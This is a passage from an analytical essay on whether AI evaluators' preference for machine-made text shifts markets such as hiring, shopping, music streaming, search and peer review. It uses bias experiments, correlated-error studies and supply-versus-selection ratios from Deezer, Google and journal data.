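Many employers keep a person in charge of the final decision, which should reduce coverage if that person judges independently. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do so in *No Thoughts Just AI*, using 528 participants recruited online. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which helped disguise the purpose of the test. Participants first chose without advice, then saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased toward one group.

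Without advice, participants filling high-status jobs picked mostly White candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 75% when the AI recommended White candidates about 74% of the time, a level of bias taken from tests of real models, and to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates. Advice biased the other way had a similar effect, and participants who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted toward them.

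The 90% figure doesn't mean that people obeyed the AI nine times in ten, because they would have picked a White majority about half the time anyway. A better measure is how far the advice moved them from their own rate toward the AI's:

weight on the AI = (rate with advice − rate without) / (AI's rate − rate without).

For the severely biased AI, this ratio is (0.904 − 0.493)/(1 − 0.493), or 0.81, for high-status jobs and between 0.67 and 0.74 for low-status jobs. For the moderately biased AI, it ranges from about 0.8 to 1, so people corrected the bias less when it was less obvious. A preference rate of 0.55 would be even harder to notice.

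A decision in which AI advises and a person signs off should therefore count as roughly 0.7 to 1 of an AI decision. If AI decides 20% of applications alone and advises on another 30%, with a weight of 0.8, coverage is 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.30, or 44%. The weight might be lower in practice. Wilson and colleagues tested racial bias rather than a bias toward machine-made text, and their participants were not professional recruiters. The main candidates were also equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier work in which employers with small applicant pools shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of an algorithm's ranking 18% to 31% of the time.

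### Shopping, search and peer review

The number of people who use AI limits its coverage in shopping. According to data.europa.eu, about a quarter of people in the EU had used generative AI for private purposes in the previous three months. If they had handed every purchase to it, and bought as much as everyone else, AI agents would have decided about 25% of purchases, which only just reaches the bottom of the break-even range for GPT-4's product copy. Most private use is presumably not shopping, so real coverage at the time of the survey must have been far lower. But use is growing quickly, and 64% of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI for some purpose, so this limit will soon rise. The limit also leaves out AI that shops use to rank or recommend products.

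Unlike in shopping, software already orders nearly every page of search results, but it is still unclear how strongly each ranking system favors machine-made text. Readers still decide which result to open, so their tastes count too. When an AI assistant reads the results and writes an answer, it makes that choice for them.

In peer review, the share of reviews that contain AI-written text is a poor measure of coverage. A text detector may flag reviews by people who judged the paper themselves and used a model only to tidy up the English, as well as reviews by people who delegated the judgement and submitted the model's verdict. If one of three reviewers delegates the judgement and the editor averages the scores, coverage for that paper is about a third. It is higher if the editor also asks a model to summarise the reviews.

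### Why different models don't cancel out

When companies use many different models instead of relying on a single one, the models' quirks cancel out. If one overrates long listings and another overrates short ones, neither length gains much overall. But no amount of averaging removes a preference that all the models share, like the one Żatuchin found in the PNAS data.

Even the quirks cancel out less than independent errors would, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more, even when different companies had built them.

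The team also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. If m evaluators have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

With independent errors, averaging ten models would shrink the typical error by 68%. With ρ at 0.65, it shrinks by only 17%.

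An applicant rejected by one employer is therefore more likely to be rejected by the next. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers each picked a quarter of the applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

Part of the agreement reflects good judgement, since weak applicants should do badly everywhere. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tried to separate good judgement from shared bias. They tested ten models before and after post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as users want. Post-training made the models give more weight to skills and qualifications, and their choices became much more alike. The share of candidates whom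 at least nine of the ten models would usually reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

But post-training also gave most of the models the same bias. Eight of the ten became less likely to choose older applicants, and after post-training the models shut out 20.1% of older candidates compared with 14.5% of younger ones. Bone and colleagues did not test whether the models prefer machine-made text, but their results show how developers can independently give their models the same bias while improving their judgement.

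The pymetrics records show a similar pattern in real hiring. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% received negative recommendations for all ten, more than chance would predict. In an earlier study that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies, rejections fitted the pattern expected if each employer decided independently. But the pymetrics models were not identical, and Bommasani and colleagues calculated that if every applicant had applied for every position, each would have been recommended by at least one model.

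Some economic theory gives less cause for concern about this kind of uniformity, which researchers call *algorithmic monoculture*. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that, in its model of a hiring market, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument by Peng and Garg that applicants may benefit on average, because those with several offers can choose among them. Both results concern total or average benefit, which can stay high while the mix of winners changes, and for culture the mix is what matters. An unusual human-written novel needs only one enthusiastic publisher, but it is less likely to find one if all publishers consult models that favor similar books.

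### Labels and disclosure

People often mark work down when they learn that a machine made it. In Haverals and Martin's literary experiment, true labels reduced how often people chose GPT-4's version from 55.3% to 47.8%, and the AI evaluators' rate fell much further. If each group made half the decisions, labels would change s from +0.05 to −0.22. Most of that change would come from the AI evaluators, so a label that only people can see would have much less effect. If AI evaluators chose machine-made work at the marketplace's rate (b = 0.55) and people chose it at the labeled rate (h = 0.478), machine-made work would gain even if AI made only 31% of decisions.

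Labels also depend on producers' honesty. If a machine-made work is falsely labeled as human, both versions carry the same label, and people presumably choose as they would without labels. By that reasoning, the human penalty in this experiment would disappear if about 30% of machine-made works were falsely labeled.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative models to put a machine-readable mark on their output. It also requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The disclosure rule doesn't cover ordinary product listings. The mark could matter more for them because AI evaluators could detect it, although copying or rewriting the text may remove it. The size of the effect would depend on whether platforms let their evaluators use the mark, and on whether evaluators are as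 biased against machine-written product descriptions as they are against machine-written literature.

Other rules and public attitudes also affect how many decisions AI makes. DLA Piper reads the ICO's report as a strong signal that enforcement may follow if employers lack safeguards. TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI* reported in August 2026 on a YouGov poll in which 64% of people in Britain rejected the use of AI to filter job applications. A poll is weak evidence of what employers will do, especially when they receive thousands of applications. A rule that only requires a person to sign off on AI decisions would do very little to reduce the number AI effectively makes, because people follow AI advice so closely.

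### Filters and demotion

A platform can act on machine-made work directly by removing it or ranking it lower. If a filter removes a fraction r of machine-written listings and a fraction f of human-written ones in each round, it multiplies the odds of a machine-written listing by (1 − r)/(1 − f). The marketplace's evaluator multiplies those odds by about 1.1. A filter that removed one in ten machine-written listings each week, and no human-written ones, would cancel the bias. If it also removed 1% of human-written listings by mistake, it would have to remove about 11% of machine-written ones.

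So a weak opposing force can hold back a weak bias for as long as both last, but a strong bias is harder to offset. If b is 0.78, the average for product descriptions in the PNAS data, the filter would have to remove 36% of machine-written listings each round while they are rare and more than half once they are common.

Demotion does the same without removing anything. Subtracting 0.18 standard deviations from the score of each machine-written listing would make the evaluator neutral. Either method needs a reliable way to identify machine-made text, and sellers would have a reason to evade detection by lightly editing the text. A platform must also want to do this, and one that earns a commission on every sale may not care who wrote the listing and may even provide the writing tool.

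### Competition from better judges

Economists have long argued that biased selectors lose out under competition. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker reasoned that an employer who turns away good workers out of prejudice ends up with higher costs or lower output. Less prejudiced rivals can hire those workers and, in a competitive market, take business from the employer. By the same reasoning, a shopping agent that picks worse kettles because their descriptions sound right should lose users to one that picks better kettles.

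The strength of this pressure depends on how much the bias costs. Suppose an agent judges quality perfectly except that it adds d to the score of a machine-written listing, and that the quality of kettles follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The agent chooses wrongly only when the human-written listing is for the better kettle by less than d. In a mixed pair, the fraction of the benefit of comparing the two kettles that the user loses is

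1 − e^(−d²/4).

When b is 0.55, d is 0.18 and the loss is 0.8%. The loss rises to 7% when b is 0.65 and to 26% when b is 0.78. For small biases, the loss rises with the square of d, while the effect on the machine-written share rises in proportion to d, so halving a small bias halves its effect on culture but cuts the loss to users by three-quarters. Competition could therefore correct the strong preferences found for product copy and leave a slight preference in place, because no shopper would notice a loss of less than 1%.

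Competition may fail to remove discrimination for other reasons. Kenneth Arrow objected that Becker's theory predicts that the discrimination it was meant to explain will disappear. Becker himself recognised that a business can profit from catering to prejudice if its customers share it. Competition also corrects bias only if some rival has better judgement. If every shopping agent runs on one of a few models with similar tastes, users cannot switch to a better one.

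Companies could still gain by choosing differently from their competitors. Kim and colleagues describe a model by Raghavan in which companies benefit from both accuracy and difference, so a company may do better with another language model, or with more randomness in its choices, than with the most accurate language model available. For example, an employer can hire good applicants whom the popular models reject. This incentive grows as more employers use the same model, so it may limit how widely any one model is used, but it does little to counter a taste that nearly all models share.

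### Evaluators that ignore style

Developers can also try to remove the preference itself. Telling an evaluator to disregard authorship had uneven results in the hiring experiment by Xu, Li and Jiang. Developers can instead rewrite both texts in the same style before the evaluator compares them. Żatuchin cites work in which this reduced models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. If it reduced a general preference for machine-made text by as much, the marketplace's b would fall from 0.55 to between 0.525 and 0.533, and machine-written listings would take 34 to 45 rounds to become the majority, instead of 23.

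Rewriting may work better against the general preference than against self-preference, since a model that favours its own answers may do so for their content as well as their style. But it is safe only if the rewritten versions are used just for judging. If a platform also showed them to buyers, every listing would be machine-written after one round.

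## Checking predictions against observed shares

Cheap production can raise the machine-made share of a market even if every evaluator is neutral. Graphite, a marketing agency, analyzed 55,400 English-language web articles in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Machine-written articles made up 36% of new ones in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch, and have stayed near 50% since early 2025. The rise alone doesn't show whether evaluators sped it up or slowed it down.

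### Comparing what is chosen with what is offered

A simple test separates selection from supply. If machine-made work has a share p of the works on offer and a share q of the works chosen, then

chosen-to-offered ratio = [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)].

Suppose AI tracks make up 30% of the uploads to a music service but receive 1% of the plays. Their odds are 1/99 among plays and 30/70 among uploads. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of about 0.024, which means that an AI track gets, on average, about one-fortieth as many plays as a human-made one. A ratio above 1 means selection for AI work, and below 1 means selection against it.

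In the invented marketplace, one round of paired contests with b at 0.55 gives a ratio of 1.10, and promoting only the top 5% gives 1.43. If a cheap writing tool raised the machine-written share of listings from 10% to 50% and the evaluator was neutral, the machine-written share of sales would also rise to 50%, but the ratio would stay at 1.

The ratio reflects everything that affects success, including quality, age, marketing and platform rules, so it can be below 1 even if the evaluator slightly prefers machine prose.

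### Music streaming

The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, which Wendel (2026) wrote for the company. These tracks make up more than half of deliveries on peak days but only 1% to 3% of streams.

Many of those streams are fraudulent, often played by bots to collect royalties. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of all streams. If AI tracks get 3 of every 100 streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, 0.45 are genuine, out of 92 genuine streams in total, so AI tracks get 0.49% of real listening.

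The table applies this correction to three sets of figures. The earliest comes from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, which put fraud at up to 70% of AI streams. The last row uses the 2025 fraud rates and takes 50% as the share on offer.

| Date | AI share of deliveries | AI share of streams | Ratio | Ratio without fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
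| November 2025 | 34% | 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| January 2026 | 39% | 1–3% | 0.02–0.05 | 0.003–0.008 |
| October 2026 | About 50% | 1–3% | 0.01–0.03 | 0.002–0.005 |

The fraud rates for AI tracks are upper limits, so the true ratios probably lie between the last two columns. Without the correction for fraud, AI tracks seem to have become more successful between November and January, but fraud could account for the whole increase.

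Deliveries are new tracks, while streams cover the whole catalogue, including decades of human hits. This mismatch lowers the ratio, but it can't explain such a large gap. Deezer detected over 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. For those to be only 3% of its catalogue, the catalogue would need to contain 1.4 billion tracks, far more than any streaming service offers.

The result is weaker evidence of listeners' taste because Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Playlists from other services provide a rough check. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. If each person had 500 tracks and the AI tracks were scattered at random, AI tracks would need to make up only 0.17% of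 the total to produce that figure. AI music may therefore be a small share of people's collections even where Deezer's filter doesn't apply.

These figures depend on Deezer's own detector. The company says it filters out 99.9% of AI music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). False alarms could matter more than misses, because nearly all plays are of human music. If the detector wrongly flagged tracks that account for 1% of human plays, those errors alone would produce the lower estimate of AI's share of streams.

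### Web articles

For web articles, the supply and selection figures closest in date come from 2025. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms that June, along with articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited in answers to a smaller set of questions. Çelebi (2025), in *Graphite*, reports the agency's estimate that AI generated 52% of new articles at about the same time.

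Both estimates used a detector called Surfer. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) gives its error rates in Graphite's tests: it flagged 4.2% of human articles as AI and missed 0.6% of articles by GPT-4o. If f is the rate of false alarms and m is the rate of misses, the corrected share is

true share = (observed share − f) / (1 − f − m).

This lowers the share on offer from 52% to 50%, but it has a larger effect where AI articles are rare.

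| Articles chosen | Observed AI share | Ratio | Corrected AI share | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, first two pages | 14% | 0.15 | 10% | 0.11 |
| Google, top result | 7% | 0.07 | 3% | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT and Perplexity citations | 18% | 0.20 | 14% | 0.17 |

More than half of the articles in Google's top position that Surfer flagged as AI may therefore be human-written. Graphite's newer supply figure, 49.9% for the first quarter of 2026, would barely change the ratios. It averages results from three detectors, Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero, which each flagged less than 2% of human articles.

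The age of the articles is a bigger problem than detector error. Search results include many pages from before ChatGPT, while the supply figure covers only new articles. If 73% of the articles in Google's results were that old and the ranking was neutral among the rest, AI articles would make up 52% of the remaining 27%, or 14% of all results. The ratio of 0.15 therefore doesn't prove that Google's ranking disfavours AI articles. Graphite also compared one AI page and one human page for the same search term, and found that the human pages ranked higher on average. That comparison controls for the topic, but not for a page's age or its site's reputation.

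In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) found a similar share of AI text in citations. Using Pangram, they classified as AI text about 16% of the unique sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited for 712 queries on politics, health and the environment. To calculate a ratio, we would also need the AI share of all the pages available on those topics.

The supply figures provide one check on the model of winners and imitators. With a preference for machine-made work and full carry-over, the machine-made share should keep rising toward 100%, but the machine-made share of new articles has stayed near 50% for five quarters. Graphite suspects that publishers noticed how poorly AI articles do in search. If so, selection is affecting supply, but in the opposite direction to what the small-bias claim predicts. Most publishers who wanted to use AI may also have already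 started.

### Scientific papers

Journals can provide a better comparison than streaming services or search engines because their editors know exactly which works they were offered. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report what happened to 4,715 papers submitted to the management journal *Organization Science* after ChatGPT's launch. They used Pangram 3.1 to estimate how much of each abstract was written by AI. For works from a single pool, the chosen-to-offered ratio is one group's success rate divided by the other's. The table compares each group with the papers that had little or no AI writing.

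| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Invitations to revise | Success rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 329 | 11.9% | 1 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 101 | 13.1% | 1.10 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 40 | 5.6% | 0.47 |
| Over 70% | 473 | 15 | 3.2% | 0.27 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The last ratio is based on only 15 successful papers, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.16 to 0.44, but even the upper end is well below 1.

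The ratio of 0.27 is probably too low, because many of the papers with the most AI writing seem to have been awaiting a decision. Of the 144 that editors sent to reviewers, 46 had neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise, compared with 97 of 1,550 in the group with the least AI writing. If the undecided papers do as well as the decided ones in their group, the ratio rises to about 0.37.

The editors probably didn't know which papers contained AI writing, and Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors were responding to quality. When the analysis compared papers by the same author, AI use no longer had a statistically significant effect on decisions. The low ratio may therefore depend more on which authors use AI heavily than on how AI changes a given author's paper.

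People made most of these decisions, although more than 30% of the journal's reviews used some AI, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals*. The data are therefore better evidence of the forces opposing machine-made work than of AI evaluators' preferences.

The pattern is weaker at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. *MELD* (2026) ranked papers by how strongly a detector associated their abstracts with AI. Acceptance rates were roughly constant across the nine-tenths of papers with the weakest association and lower only in the remaining tenth.

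### How detector error distorts the test

A detector that errs at the same rates on chosen and rejected works can't create a false effect, because two equal shares will still look equal. It usually makes a real effect look smaller, as Surfer did with the Google results. But if its error rates differ between the two groups, it can create a false effect or hide a real one.

Suppose that 30% of the works on offer and 30% of the works chosen are machine-made, so the true odds ratio is 1. The detector never flags human work, but it misses 10% of the machine-made works on offer and 50% of those chosen, perhaps because successful writers use newer models. The observed shares are then 27% and 15%, which give an odds ratio of 0.48 and make a neutral evaluator look strongly biased against machine-made work.

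If machine-made works make up 40% of those chosen, the true ratio is 1.56. But if the detector misses a third of them, the observed share is 27% on both sides of the comparison, and the preference disappears from the data.

Differences this large are realistic. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested the detector Pangram 3.3.2 on scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT that 23 model versions had rewritten. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from 2026. Its miss rate also varied by field, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences.

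In Graphite's tests, Pangram missed at most 3.5% of the articles by each of three models. Those models wrote whole articles from short summaries, while Nakajima and Mizuno's models rewrote human abstracts. Rewriting may leave fewer signs of AI, so Pangram's low error rate on the articles may not apply to the abstracts.

Using different detectors for the works on offer and the works chosen can be just as misleading. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) used two methods to estimate AI use in the same group of computer science review papers from 2025, and got 28.2% with one and 43.3% with the other, Pangram. Using the lower figure for works on offer and the higher one for works chosen would give an odds ratio of 1.94 even if selection favored neither AI nor human work.

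The methods may also define "machine-made" differently. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that Pangram flagged about 3% of reviews that people had written and only polished with AI. Those flags are errors if the forecast counts polished work as human-written, but not if it counts it as machine-made.

### Comparing works that are equally popular

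The chosen-to-offered ratio combines hits with obscure songs, so it can't separate a preference for machine-made work from the effects of popularity. A method from Newberry and Plotkin's *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (preprint 2021, journal article 2022) could help. It measures *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a variant's chance of being copied depends on how common it already is.

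They count how often each variant, such as a baby name, appears each year, then group the variants by how common they are. All variants in a group share one growth rate. If xᵢ is this year's count for variant i and sᵢ is its group's growth rate, its expected share among existing variants next year is

xᵢe^sᵢ / (x₁e^s₁ + x₂e^s₂ + …).

The method finds the growth rates that make the observed history most probable. At those rates, the expected total for each group over the whole period matches the observed total. The method counts new variants separately, so a burst of invention doesn't look like growth in existing variants.

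Newberry and Plotkin found in US records for 245 million people that names given to about one baby in 10,000 grew in popularity by 1.4% a year, while those given to more than one in 100 declined by 1.6%. Names in France, Norway and the Netherlands followed similar patterns. Rare dog breeds also grew in popularity faster than common ones.

Their analysis of biblical names is a model for studying machine-made work. Biblical names grew faster than other names at every level of popularity, and they made up nearly 40% of the names in the most common group but only 2% in the rarest. A streaming service could similarly compare the growth of AI songs and human songs that have equal numbers of plays. In the marketplace, if sellers copied whole listings and the platform counted the copies, machine-written listings would outgrow equally common human-written ones by about 10% a round.

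A gap between the two growth rates could have causes other than listeners' preferences. Existing girls' names grew about 0.66% a year more slowly than boys' names, which Newberry and Plotkin attribute to a greater supply of new girls' names. Each girl given a new name is one fewer girl given an existing one. Similarly, existing AI songs could grow slowly because new AI songs keep replacing them, even if listeners like both kinds of music equally.

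The effect of novelty can also be mistaken for an effect of popularity. In a simulation where each new dog breed was slightly more attractive than the last, rare breeds grew faster, much as they did in the real data. Most AI songs are new, so a fair comparison should match songs by age as well as by plays. It should also separate plays that a recommender started from plays that listeners chose themselves, since otherwise the growth rates would combine the effects of both kinds of evaluator.

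### Changing the evaluator while supply stays the same

To show that an AI evaluator causes a shift, researchers need to change the evaluator without changing the supply. The marketplace could freeze its listings for a week and randomly assign half its shoppers to an AI ranking and the rest to the old one. Suppose the old ranking gives a ratio of 0.50, because most machine-written listings are for worse kettles, and the AI ranking gives 0.55. The AI ranking has then raised the odds of machine-written listings by 10%, even though both ratios are far below 1.

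A test like this would need about 18,000 sales in each half to detect the effect of b = 0.55 with 80% power, assuming 10% of listings are machine-written and the old ranking is neutral.

Without random assignment, researchers could compare sales just before and after a platform switches to AI ranking or updates its model, since an update can change what AI shoppers buy. The comparison would need to end before sellers had time to rewrite their listings. Comparing with a similar platform that made no such change would help rule out other causes, such as a holiday sale.

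No public data for music, web articles or scientific papers yet separate the effect of AI curation from supply, popularity and human taste, though some come close. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Deezer removed AI songs from automated and editorial playlists to see how many people were playing them of their own accord. This changed the curation while leaving the songs available, but the main finding was that about 70% of the streams were fraudulent. Measuring the effect of curation would require genuine plays per song before and after the removal. Even then, the result would combine the effects of automated and editorial playlists.

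Peer review offers another way to check the predictions, because some papers happen to get a reviewer who uses AI and others don't. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites *The AI review lottery*, a study by Latona and colleagues. According to that study's title, AI-assisted reviews raise scores and acceptance rates. Among papers with similar ratings, however, *MELD* found no consistent link between the share of a paper's reviews that a detector flagged as AI and its chance of acceptance. A general boost from AI reviewers would change the machine-made share only if AI-assisted papers benefited more than others.

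Google search comes closest to a controlled comparison, because its AI Overviews (the machine-written summaries above the results) answer the same query as the ordinary ranking. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that 29.8% of the web domains cited in the summaries did not appear in the first page of results for the same query. The two systems therefore select quite differently, and running the same AI-text detector on both sets of pages would show whether they also differ in how much machine-written text they select.

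In a 2026 study summarised by *User First Intelligence* (2026), Kakimov and colleagues looked at queries on subjects that can affect people's money or wellbeing. AI Overviews cited machine-written documents more often than human-written ones, even after the analysis controlled for how highly the documents ranked in retrieval. Controlling for rank removes much of the influence of supply and of the earlier ranking, but two documents with the same rank can still differ in how clearly they answer the question. The result therefore suggests a preference for machine-made text but doesn't prove it.
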